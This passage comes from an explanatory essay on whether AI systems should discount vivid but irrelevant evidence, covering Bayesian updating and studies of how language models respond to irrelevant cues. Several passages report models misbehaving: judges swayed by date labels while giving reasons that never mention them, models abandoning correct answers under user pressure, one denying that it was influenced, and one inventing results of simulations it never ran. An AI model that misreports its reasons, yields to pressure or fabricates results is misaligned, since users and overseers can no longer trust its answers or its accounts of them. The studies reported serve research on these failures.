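# Should AI systems discount vivid but non-probative evidence when updating beliefs?

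## What makes evidence vivid, and what makes it probative

Vivid but non-probative evidence makes a claim easier to picture or feel without making it more likely to be true. Psychologists have studied its effect on people for more than forty years, and courts have rules for keeping some of it from juries. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now process the same kind of material in the web pages, messages and documents that people give them. Deciding whether it should affect their answers requires separating vividness from probative value, which are easy to confuse. An invented case shows the difference.

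Suppose a warehouse burned down last night, and someone claims the fire started in the electrical wiring. Suppose also that wiring causes about one in five fires in buildings of this kind, so a reader who knows nothing else puts the chance at 0.20. A neighbour then reports that the building's lights flickered that evening. This is weak evidence, since neighbours misremember and lights flicker for many reasons. In a second version, the same report comes with a photo of the warehouse taken the summer before, which shows the building intact and in sunshine, with no wiring or fire visible.

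Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change belief, settles how far each item ought to move the reader. Its odds form is the easiest to work with:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

Here H is the claim, ¬H its denial and E the evidence, and P(H | E) means the probability of H assuming E. The posterior odds are the odds on the claim given the evidence. They equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. This follows because P(H | E) is P(H and E) divided by P(E), and P(¬H | E) is P(¬H and E) divided by P(E), so P(E) cancels when we divide the first by the second.

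The prior odds on a wiring fire are 1 to 4. If a neighbour would give such a report after 60 in 100 wiring fires and 20 in 100 other fires, the likelihood ratio is 3, the posterior odds are 3 to 4, and the probability of a wiring fire is 3/7, or about 0.43. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* reaches the same result for a medical test that comes out positive in 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. Only the likelihood ratio affects the update, and it is 3 in both cases, even though 90% sounds more impressive than 60%.

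Somebody could have taken the photo last summer and attached it today, whatever started the fire, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it leaves the odds at 3 to 4. A reader who sees the photo and ends at a probability of 0.6 holds odds of 3 to 2, which is twice 3 to 4, and so has treated the photo as if its ratio were 2. The same calculation works for any cue, meaning any feature of how someone presents a claim. Dividing a judge's odds with the cue by their odds without it gives the ratio the judge in effect assigned to it.

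### Probative evidence

Evidence is probative when its likelihood ratio, given everything else already known, differs from 1, and non-probative when the ratio is 1. A ratio above 1 supports the claim and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Lawyers use a similar idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* takes an example from the legal scholar Richard Lempert, in which the blood at a crime scene and the accused's blood are both type A. If half of the possible suspects have type A, the match has a ratio of 2. If only a quarter have it, the ratio is 4, so the match is stronger evidence.

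Some legal scholars instead measure probative value by how far the evidence shifts the probability. The same likelihood ratio can produce very different shifts. A ratio of 3 moves a reader from 0.20 to 0.43, but it moves someone who starts at 0.90 only to 0.96. Because the shift depends on the starting probability, the ratio is the better measure for comparing cues across claims.

Not everyone accepts the likelihood ratio as an account of relevance. In one counterexample, an accused man drove to a certain town on a certain day. The prosecution says he went to commit a murder, and the defence says he went to visit his mother. The drive fits both stories equally well, so its likelihood ratio is 1, yet a court would hear about it. The usual reply is that a court can hear evidence because it helps the court understand the other evidence, as a floor plan does. This reply seems good enough for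 the narrower question of what to believe. A floor plan may help a juror understand the testimony, which then changes the juror's belief according to its own ratio. The warehouse photo might likewise help a reader understand the other evidence without itself justifying any change in belief.

A harder problem is that nobody has the figures outside cases like blood types. Even there, someone has to decide which population the suspects come from, such as a town or the inmates of one prison, and the ratio changes with the choice. The 60 and 20 in the warehouse case are made up. But the photo's ratio is much easier to judge than that of the neighbour's report. A reader can tell that it is 1 by seeing that the photo would turn up equally often either way, without knowing how often. A cue that plainly proves nothing therefore makes a cleaner test than one that may carry a little information, such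 as a confident tone.

### Vividness and its neighbours

Information is vivid when it is concrete, easily pictured or emotionally striking. Much of the research goes back to the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, who in 1980 described vivid information as "likely to attract and hold our attention and to excite the imagination". Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, quote that definition and note that other psychologists use the word for a person's capacity to form mental images. Here, vividness means a property of the message. Experimenters have made messages vivid by adding photographs, swapping abstract words for concrete ones, and replacing statistics with a story.

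Braddock, Schumann and colleagues (2022), in *The Moderating Effects of “Dark” Personality Traits and Message Vividness*, relay the criticism that the 1980 definition wrongly includes emotional interest and mental imagery, which are effects on the audience rather than features of the message. They instead define vividness by how specific a message is about people, their actions, the setting and the outcome. The criticism applies more strongly to language models, because we can check whether a sentence names a street and a time of day but not whether it excited a model's imagination. Where emotional wording counts as part of vividness, it has to be measured by human readers' ratings.

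Salience differs from vividness because it depends on the surroundings. A dull line stands out if it is in bold type, but a gruesome story does not stand out among equally gruesome stories. Emotional force and vividness can also occur separately. The sentence "the biopsy was positive" contains no imagery but may devastate the person who reads it, while a sharp photo of a bowl of nuts is vivid but unlikely to upset anyone.

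Relevance causes more confusion because the word has two senses. In law it means roughly what probative means, but in everyday use it means being on topic, and vivid material is often on topic without being evidence of anything. Smith and Shaffer (2000), in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, gave 45 students health messages with the same arguments in different wording. The plain version included the argument that alcohol slows reactions and so makes accidents more likely. One vivid version used the phrase "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", and the other had reactions slowing "to a snail's pace". The students rated the two vivid versions about equally vivid (8.1 and 7.9 on a nine-point scale, against 6.4 for the plain one), but they recalled about six and a half arguments from the version with the accidents and only about four from each of the others. They recalled more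 from that version because its imagery fit the theme of the message and the snail image did not, but neither phrase is evidence that alcohol is dangerous.

Derksen (2019), in *Truthiness and Law*, uses "non-probative" for information that does not indicate truth. Derksen's example is a photo of macadamia nuts beside the claim that macadamias come from the same evolutionary family as the peach. The photo is on topic but doesn't show whether the two plants are related, yet people who saw it were more inclined to call the claim true.

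Finally, an item's informativeness is how much a reader can learn from it about any subject. The summer photo is quite informative, since a reader could count the warehouse's windows and guess at the building's age, but none of that information bears on the wiring.

Vividness and probative value vary independently. Security footage of sparks leaping from the fuse box, with flames a moment later, is extremely vivid. It would also be very improbable if the fire had begun anywhere else, so its likelihood ratio is high. An alarm log entry that records a short circuit two minutes before the first smoke is dull but strong evidence. The building's floor area is also dull, and it has no bearing on where the fire began.

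### Relative to what is already known

Whether an item is probative depends on what else the reader knows. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman dies in a fall down an escalator at a shopping mall, and her husband's record of violence against her does little to show that he caused it. If she had died of injuries at home, and the question were whether she fell on the stairs or he attacked her, the same record would count for a lot. The warehouse photo can also become probative. If the reader doubts that the neighbour lives near the building, and the photo was plainly taken from the neighbour's window, it is evidence about whether to trust the report, and its ratio is no longer 1.

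Learning one fact can also make a previously useful piece of evidence irrelevant, which is called screening off. Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) explains it with a lawn sprinkler that runs during a tenth of the night and, while it runs, leaves the sidewalk slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should raise it to 90%, and the fact that it is night no longer matters, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler.

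A mathematical proof works in much the same way. A mathematician announces a theorem and is very sure of it. Before anyone has looked at the proof, that assurance is evidence, because competent mathematicians are less often sure of false theorems than of true ones. Then a computer program verifies every step of the proof. The theorem now holds whether its author was confident or sheepish, and the author's confidence has a ratio of 1, although nothing about the author has changed. In the notation of *Argument Screens Off Authority*:

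$$P(\text{truth}\mid\text{argument},\text{expert})=P(\text{truth}\mid\text{argument})$$

Outside mathematics, an argument seldom screens off the expert's authority so completely. The same essay acknowledges that a real expert is more likely to know of counterevidence the argument leaves out, and that judging a single step may take years of experience. A reader who can't follow the argument also has to rely mostly on the expert's word. Even the computer-checked proof leaves a small gap, because the program verifies a formal statement, and it still takes skill and trust to decide whether that statement matches the theorem the author wrote in English.

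An AI system therefore can't use a fixed list of cue types to decide what to disregard, because the same cue can be probative in one case and not in another. For example, a speaker's confidence may deserve some weight when they assert a claim without support, but none when the claim comes with a checked proof.

### Discounting, ignoring and penalising

Discounting a cue means reducing its influence on belief to what its likelihood ratio warrants, which may be none. The summer photo warrants none, so the reader stays at 0.43. Security footage with a likelihood ratio of, say, 20 would raise the odds from 3:4 to 15:1, a probability of 0.94, and a reader who discounts correctly would accept the full increase.

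Ignoring all pictures is a cruder policy because it leaves the reader at 0.43 in both cases, which is right for the summer photo but badly wrong for the footage.

Penalising a cue means treating it as evidence against a claim when it isn't. A reader who has learned to distrust pictures might give the summer photo a ratio of one half, and fall to odds of 3 to 8, or a probability of 0.27. Those odds are too low by a factor of two, so the error is as large as ending at 0.6, where the odds are too high by the same factor. But if people with weak cases attach irrelevant photos more often than people with strong ones, the photo's true ratio is below 1, and a reader who marks the claim down is discounting properly. To tell penalising from proper discounting, the reader needs to know who attaches photos and when, which they can't learn from the photo alone.

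### What a language model is, and what it believes

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. It writes by picking one token after another. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts very large quantities of text well. In instruction tuning, they train it on examples of requests and good answers, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise have added more questions like it. They then train it on preferences. People or other models choose the better of two answers, and developers commonly train a reward model to predict those choices, then use its scores to train the language model further. Developers also train many recent models on problems whose answers a program can check.

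"Updating" here means a change in a model's output when someone adds text to its prompt. The model may give a different answer, assign a different probability to the same answer, or state a different level of confidence. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief shift in a similar way, comparing the model's replies to the same question before and after it has read or discussed something. This definition of updating excludes training, which alters the model's weights and so carries over into every later conversation. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

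*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether such outputs count as beliefs. The study used 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about decisions or bets. If the model acts as though it holds a belief, one hidden number per case should predict its answers to questions left out of the fit. For the strongest models it did, ranking outcomes correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Asking once for a probability recovered over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models were less coherent and often required better odds when a choice was framed as a bet.

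This makes stated probability a reasonable gauge for strong models and a poor one for weak models. The model also has to be asked more than once. When Smolin and Wilder let two models reason in writing before giving a probability, about half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to write.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work in which models' reported credences break basic axioms of probability. It also cites a philosophical argument that attributing belief requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, so a single verbal report is not enough. A model's stated position and its choice of action can also shift at different rates. Geng and colleagues found that after a debate with another model, Claude 4 Sonnet shifted its stated position in 25% of cases and its choice of action in 40%, while GPT-5 shifted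 its stated position in 55% and its choice of action in 41%.

An item is non-probative if the probability of the claim should be the same with it as without it. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested something close to this by giving models a supporting passage that belonged to a different question. On science questions, the average stated confidence of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 0.93 with no passage to 0.86 with the unrelated one. Material that proves nothing can lower confidence as well as raise it, though the model is old and the figures average over whatever answers it gave.

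A belief also has a weight, the amount of evidence behind it. Someone who has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses and someone who has seen it land heads a hundred times in two hundred will both put the chance of heads at 0.5, but five more heads should move the first person's estimate far more. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports that language models can give the same answer now and still respond differently to new evidence. When a model had been told a rate, one way of asking produced a belief that no evidence moved, while another produced the same correct answer but a belief with the weight of 54 observations. The warehouse photo could in principle add unwarranted weight to a belief without changing the answer. A model might answer 0.43 with or without the photo, yet revise that answer less after seeing the photo when the fire investigator's findings arrive.

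## How to test whether a cue moves a model's beliefs

The most direct way to test whether a cue affects a model is to compare its answers to a matched pair, which is two inputs that differ only in that cue. For the warehouse fire, one input would contain the neighbour's report and the other the same report plus the summer photo. If the model puts the chance of a wiring fire at 0.43 without the photo and 0.60 with it, the photo accounts for the difference, provided that nothing else changed and the difference recurs.

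### Matched pairs and control edits

Since the same change in probability means different things at different starting points, the shift in log-odds is a better measure of a cue's effect:

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

p₀ is the model's probability without the cue, p₁ is its probability with the cue, and ln is the natural logarithm. Δ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that the model in effect gave the cue. For the photo, Δ is ln 2, or 0.69, but it should be 0. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which makes it easy to average shifts or subtract one from another.

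A model's stated probability can vary a good deal from one run to the next, so experimenters average Δ over many pairs. They should also look at its spread. If photos raise belief in half of the claims and lower it in the other half, the average will be close to 0 even though the photos change the model's beliefs.

Any extra text may shift an answer slightly, even if it isn't persuasive. A careful test therefore includes a third version with a control edit, a change of similar size that contains no cue, such as the line "A file is attached." If the photo shifts the log-odds by 0.69 and the control edit shifts them by 0.10, the photo accounts for only the remaining 0.59. The control should stay close to the subject, because an off-topic one would make the cue's effect look too large. When Kim and colleagues gave models passages that belonged to other questions, passages from a different field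 disturbed the answers less than passages from the same field.

An experimenter can also easily change the evidence by accident while making a report more vivid. Suppose the lights "flickered" in the plain version of the neighbour's report and "buzzed and stuttered" in the vivid one. Buzzing is a sign of faulty wiring, so the vivid version contains better evidence for a wiring fire, and it is not an error for a model to rate that cause as more likely.

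The two versions should go to the model in separate conversations. A model that sees both can make its answers agree, which would hide an effect that ordinary users, who send only one version, would still get. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar problem in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers broke the basic rules of probability, for example because the chances of exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1. With each question in its own conversation, violations turned up in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule. With the questions together in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for the smaller Gemma 4 31B. Separate conversations make the answers noisier, which is another reason to use many pairs.

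A model can get a perfect result on such pairs by ignoring all evidence. A program that answers 0.20 to every question about the warehouse shows no shift when the photo appears, but it also shows no shift for the security footage, whose likelihood ratio of 20 should move the log-odds by about 3. A good test therefore also includes pairs that add real evidence, and requires the model to update on those. The same design works for almost any cue, including a plausible explanation, the subject of the JUPE benchmark.

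### Contested questions and real web pages

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, ran an early test of this sort on real web pages. They had GPT-4 write contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on each side. From each page they took the passage most relevant to the question. Two models then labelled which side each passage took, and the researchers kept only the passages on which the two agreed. For the main model this left 238 questions and 2,208 passages of about 365 words each.

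The model under test read one paragraph that supported yes and one that supported no, and had to answer from those two texts alone. A paragraph's win-rate is the share of such contests in which the model gave that paragraph's answer:

$$\mathrm{WR}(p_{\text{yes}},q)=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mathcal{P}_{q,\text{no}}}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(p_{\text{yes}},p,q)=\text{yes}]\big]$$

In this formula, f is the model's answer to question q, the bracket equals 1 when that answer is yes and 0 otherwise, and the average runs over the opposing paragraphs. A paragraph that wins six of eight contests has a win-rate of 0.75. Each paragraph in the analysis faced at least five opponents, and the researchers ran every contest in both orders because models tend to favour a text based on its position.

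Wan and colleagues first looked for features that correlated with a high win-rate. Readability and vocabulary range made no difference in any of the five models. Perplexity and positive sentiment had small effects that varied by model. A paragraph's similarity to the question mattered much more, except for GPT-4, where only 38 paragraphs were left to compare.

A correlation can't show that resemblance caused the wins, so the researchers then edited the paragraphs. Six edits changed the style. Three of these added scientific references, more information on the general topic, or an invented author's contact details, and the other three made the text more confident, more technical, or more objective. Four further edits made the text more relevant to the question. One of them added "The following text is about the question" at the top, followed by the question. As a control, the researchers added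 "Thanks for reading!" at the end.

The relevance edits raised win-rates substantially compared with that control, while the stylistic edits had neutral or negative effects. The line at the top is the most telling case because it repeats the question and contains no information about the answer. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the models should have disregarded it. Another relevance edit is less clear-cut because it added a sentence that stated the paragraph's answer outright. For example, the sentence might state that making bottled water uses more water than the bottle holds. An assertion from a web page is weak testimony, but it may deserve a little weight.

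The stylistic results are harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues regard the references' lack of effect on the models as a departure from human judgement, since people find references convincing. But a language model had inserted these references under instructions to leave the content alone, so they added no support, and giving them no weight happened to be right. The rewrites also changed more than style. In one printed example, a model rewrote a passage on landline telephones to sound more objective and dropped its advice to verify strange requests by landline. A lower win-rate after such an edit may come from the missing argument rather than the tone. The edits that only added a fixed line, such as the question or the contact details, produced pairs that were much better matched.

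Win-rate also misses small shifts. If a cue doubles the odds on yes from 1:4 to 1:2, the model still answers no and the win-rate doesn't change. So "neutral" means that the style edits seldom flipped an answer, but they may still have moved the probabilities. The models were GPT-4, Claude Instant and three versions of Llama 2, all long superseded. Their win-rates are weak evidence about present systems, though the design is still useful.

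### Why asking the model is not enough

A model may not be able to report reliably what influenced it, though asking takes much less work than testing. Wan and colleagues tried something close to this when they asked models to rate each page's credibility from one to five. The ratings had little relation to the win-rates, so they were a poor guide to whether a page would sway the model.

Research on LLM judges, which are language models that grade answers or choose between them, points the same way. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each judge had to pick the better text and give a brief reason. Invented labels followed the texts, for example one that dated the first text to 2025 and one that dated the second to 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and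 counted how much more often the judge picked the first text when it carried the newer date. They also counted how many of the written reasons mentioned the label. The results for dates on the stories were as follows:

| Judge | Shift towards the "2025" story (percentage points) | Reasons that mention the date (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 |
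| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 |

Source labels had a similar effect. Judges preferred text labelled as human-written to text labelled as written by a language model, by 16 points for GPT-4o and 45 for Gemma on the stories. No judge mentioned these labels in more than 2% of its reasons.

Some use of the dates may be defensible on the factual questions, since a scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date. On those questions, Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons, and they still shifted by 37 and 32 points. The defence is much weaker for stories, and in either case a judge that uses the date should give it as a reason.

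Mentioning a cue doesn't prove that it influenced the model, either. When the labels gave the author's ethnicity, Gemma and Qwen mentioned the labels in 25% and 46% of their reasons on the factual questions, but swapping the labels moved their choices by 0 and 3 points. A developer who relied on the written reasons would have worried about ethnicity and missed the effect of the dates.

An earlier paper, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), reported the same pattern for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o picked the first factual answer 72% of the time when that answer had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one. None of the reasons given mentioned a label. The two papers share authors and several of the GPT-4o figures, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Their judges are also old, and newer models may explain their choices better,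 though only a comparison of behaviour with and without the cue could show that.

### Discriminability and criterion

Many tests record only whether a model accepts or rejects a claim, without a probability. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, separates how well the model tells true claims from false ones (discriminability, or d′) from how readily it accepts claims of either kind (the criterion, or c).

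Suppose a judge reads 100 true and 100 false claims about what caused various fires. In one round the claims come as plain text. In another, every claim comes with a photo of the building taken before the fire. In a third, every claim comes with the fire investigator's findings. The numbers are invented:

| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
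| Plain text | 69 | 31 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 69% |
| With a photo | 84 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.50 | 67% |
| With the findings | 84 | 16 | 1.99 | 0.00 | 84% |

The last columns but one come from two formulas:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

H is the share of true claims that the judge accepts, and F is the share of false claims it accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, and 84% lies below a point one standard deviation up, so z(0.84) is about 1. With the photos, d′ is therefore about 1 − 0 = 1, and c is about −½(1 + 0) = −0.5.

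The formulas are based on a model in which each claim gives the judge some degree of conviction, and the judge accepts the claim if the conviction passes a threshold. Convictions about true claims form one bell curve and convictions about false claims form another, with the same spread and a lower centre. The distance between the two centres is d′, and the threshold's position relative to their midpoint is c. A negative c means the judge accepts claims on little conviction.

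A photo that accompanies every claim can't help separate true claims from false ones. If it makes claims feel more convincing, it pushes the curves for true and false claims up by the same amount. The distance between the curves stays the same, but more of each passes the threshold, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. The investigator's findings differ between true and false claims, so they push the curves apart. A shift in the criterion alone is therefore the sign of a non-probative cue. Measuring accuracy would barely have revealed this shift, since the share of correct verdicts fell only from 69% to 67%.

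The shift can also be expressed as a likelihood ratio. In this model, a conviction x standard deviations above the halfway point corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e^(d′x). Adding half a standard deviation to every conviction multiplies the odds by e^(0.99 × 0.50), or about 1.6, so the judge has treated each photo as if it had that likelihood ratio.

Some shifts in the criterion are reasonable. For example, a judge who learns that most of the claims in a batch are true should accept more of them. In ordinary life, the choice to attach a photo to a claim might also be evidence about whether the claim is true, but the experiment removes that information by attaching a photo to every claim. A shift in the criterion therefore shows that the cue moved the judge, but not that the same shift would be an error outside the experiment.

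### Telling correction from manipulation

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, used these measures to study what happens when a user disagrees with a model. They put about 1,860 questions in law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics to each of seven models and kept the ones the model answered the same way four times in a row. From these they took up to 150 questions that the model had answered correctly and up to 150 that it had answered incorrectly. A simulated user then used the same wording in both groups to push for a different answer, which was false in the first group and true in the second.

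The user simply disagreed, repeated the answer, claimed expertise or cited a textbook. In the control, the user only asked the model to double-check. H is the share of wrong answers that the model corrected under pressure, and F is the share of right answers that it gave up. In all seven models, every kind of pressure produced more changes than the control.

GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, came close to showing a pure shift in the criterion. When the user disagreed without repeating an answer, the model gave up 4% of its right answers and corrected 46% of its wrong ones. When the user kept repeating the answer, those figures rose to 25% and 83%. Repetition made the model more likely to change its answer (c fell from 0.92 to −0.13) but barely affected its ability to distinguish correct challenges from incorrect ones (d′ went from 1.64 to 1.61). The comparison is imperfect because repetition ran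 for up to five turns and disagreement for up to three.

Citing a textbook lowered the criterion in five of the seven models, compared with plain disagreement. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real ones could have used them to discriminate better. Instead, d′ fell in four models. Under plain disagreement, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave up 55% of its right answers and corrected 79% of its wrong ones. When the user cited a textbook, those figures rose to 97% and 93%, so the model was no longer telling its right answers from its wrong ones. More forceful wording added little in most models, and claimed authority had separate effects.

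The study also shows how a one-sided test misleads. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B corrected at least 98% of its wrong answers under every kind of pressure, but it also gave up at least 96% of its right ones. Basta and colleagues then instructed it to change an answer only when an argument or fact held up on re-examination. When users claimed expertise, the share of right answers it gave up fell from 97% to 11%, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 99% to 38%. The same instruction made GPT-6 Luna less likely to change its answer, whether the user was right or wrong, and did not raise its d′. Training a model on both kinds of case might work better than instructing it.

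The study's measure of discriminability, d′, has a weakness. The questions a model gets wrong differ from the ones it gets right, and they may be harder or leave the model less confident. A model that rechecks its work and finds a mistake will also look as if it had judged the user well. Basta and colleagues acknowledge this and treat d′ as specific to these questions. The problem matters less for comparisons between kinds of pressure, because those used the same questions throughout.

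After each conversation, the researchers asked the model whether the user's message had changed its answer. Most models that had changed their answers acknowledged the influence, and all but two denied it in fewer than 10% of replies. Ministral 3 8B, a small model from Mistral, denied it in 30.5% of the cases where it had given up a right answer. Overall, the models acknowledged influence more often than the LLM judges did, perhaps because the question was about a single obvious event. Human coders often disagreed about how to classify the replies, so the percentages are rough.

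A model can also change its answer without changing how it acts. In a separate experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents that could change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five of the seven models, including Llama, never broke the rule in 960 attempts each. An explicit rule with a clear signal seems to have protected models that gave way easily in argument, although the experiment used only one kind of request.

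### Comparing models with Bayes' rule

Tests of pressure show whether a model updates on real corrections, but not whether it updates by the right amount. Measuring that requires cases in which Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. Filbry and colleagues built one from invented protein types, with all the relevant probabilities written in the prompt. A model chose experiments, saw the results and updated its probabilities for eight possible types. Models that had to answer at once ended up giving the true type a probability more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. When recent models could reason in writing first, their updates were nearly exact. In a harder version that requires simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented the results of simulations it had never run, but it matched the ideal reasoner once it could execute code.

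This test measures arithmetic with evidence. The prompt contains no photos, stories or confident speakers, and it supplies the numbers needed to calculate every likelihood ratio. The results do suggest that poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation when a reasoning model gives weight to an irrelevant photo. The harder step is recognizing that the photo's likelihood ratio is 1, which the prompt doesn't state.

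*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters (a network's weights), on evidence that arrives over many turns. Two of its four tasks are again arithmetic. In one, the model watched 100 flips of a biased coin and predicted the next. Small models stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often gave probabilities more extreme than the flips justified. In the other, the model had to work out a viewer's taste from film ratings and predict another rating. Llama 3 70B identified the type of viewer better than the 3-billion version did, but its predicted ratings were further from the Bayesian answer. Larger models therefore don't always update better, at least when they have to answer without working through the problem.

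The other two tasks test the effect of presentation by keeping the facts fixed and changing the speaker's style. One used 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. A simulated poster told each story in a neutral, self-blaming or defensive style. No model's final verdicts differed clearly across styles, which is roughly the right result. But models that chatted with the poster rated the poster less likely to be at fault than models that only read the same facts, especially early on.

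In the medical task, simulated patients described their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on their own diagnosis. A model should take this style into account, since "worst pain ever" means less from someone who exaggerates. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the correct style a probability of about 0.80, but they didn't reliably use it when judging how urgent the case was. Several did better when the experimenters wrote the inferred style into the prompt. Samanta and colleagues used a language model to restyle the facts, so how closely the versions match depends on how accurately it rewrote them.

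The study by Kim and colleagues covers both the content and the presentation of evidence. On science questions, a passage that supported the right answer raised GPT-4o's average confidence from 0.93 to 0.99 and its accuracy from 73% to 92%, so the model did respond to real evidence. But on school mathematics problems, faulty working raised the older GPT-3.5's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

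Another test used passages that all contained the correct answer but differed in their apparent source, date, detail or method. Both models' stated confidence was higher when the passage looked stronger, but their answers were more accurate with the less reputable sources and the less detailed passages. Some extra confidence in a reputable source is reasonable, but not when the answers are less accurate. The result needs repeating on current models.

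A cue might change the weight of a belief without changing the answer, and none of these tests measures that weight. *Same Answer, Different Future* describes how to measure it by adding new evidence and seeing how far the answer moves. If someone began with no idea of a coin's bias and now estimates the chance of heads at 0.50, 12 heads in 16 new tosses should raise that estimate to about 0.55 if it rested on 64 earlier tosses, and to about 0.61 if it rested on 20.

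The researchers gave nine open models the results of 64 tosses, either as a full record or as a summary of the counts. Both versions contain the same evidence, so each should be worth 64 tosses. The models treated the record as worth between 20 and 53 tosses and the summary as worth between 9 and 151, depending on the model and the wording of the question. When three of the models reasoned in writing first, they treated both versions as worth between 58 and 67 tosses. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 weighed both versions almost correctly, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

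This is relevant to presentation only in a narrow sense, since neither a list of tosses nor a count is vivid or persuasive. The method can also be used to test vivid or persuasive cues, because an experimenter can add the same new evidence to both versions in a matched pair and compare how the model's beliefs change.

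## Vivid stories and individual cases

Decades of experiments only partly support the assumption, held by many people who write advertisements and health campaigns, that a vivid message persuades better than a plain one. A comparison between people and language models therefore has to start from a human effect that is smaller and less consistent than commonly believed.

### What vividness does to people

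In 1982 the psychologists Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and concluded that the effect of vividness was "weak if existent at all" (quoted by Blondé and Girandola). In two experiments reported by Collins and colleagues in 1988, vividness made people rate a message as more persuasive but did not change their own attitudes. Collins and colleagues suggested that people may overestimate the effect of vividness because they judge a message by how persuasive it seems.

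Some vivid messages have backfired. Smith and Shaffer describe experiments from 1993 in which Frey and Eagly played people a message arguing that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats. The plain version warned that publicity would give the terrorists what they wanted, and the vivid version called them "these foaming martyrs". When listeners could attend to whatever they liked, the vivid version persuaded them less. Smith and Shaffer suggest that people who picture such a terrorist on their own flight will want to hear about the threat. Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, give a similar explanation, in which the effect of vividness depends on whether the information that comes to mind is favourable.

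Smith and Shaffer then reused the topic of airline terrorism, with strong arguments in some versions and weak ones in others. Careful readers should agree more with the strong arguments, so the difference in agreement measures how closely people are reading. Vivid images that did not fit the message reduced this difference. This result matters more for a question about evidence than a general rise or fall in agreement would, because the irrelevant images made readers worse at telling good arguments from bad ones.

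Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. The effect of vividness, measured by Cohen's d (the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation), was 0.31 for attitudes and 0.39 for intentions to act. A d of 0.31 means the average reader of a vivid message was more favourable than about 62% of those who read the plain one. Whether the imagery fitted the argument made no significant difference. This counts against Smith and Shaffer's explanation, although Smith and Shaffer had measured recall and careful reading.

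The true average is probably lower because Blondé and Girandola left out experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages. Those experiments probably found small effects. They could use only 27 of the 57 eligible articles. The outcomes also include attitudes to products and behaviours such as smoking, and a person can come to like a product without believing anything new about it.

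### Stories that outlast a correction

Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, measured belief more directly, with a bonus for accuracy. They asked 1,500 people to guess what share of analysts had rated an invented company positively. Participants knew that every share from 0 to 100% was equally likely, so the best first guess was 50%. They then saw one analyst's verdict, good or bad, either alone or with a paragraph of reasons, such as praise for the company's leadership. Each person did this for four companies. For two of them, they then learned that the verdict was about a different company. Since each company's share was independent of the others, participants' guesses for those two should have returned to 50%.

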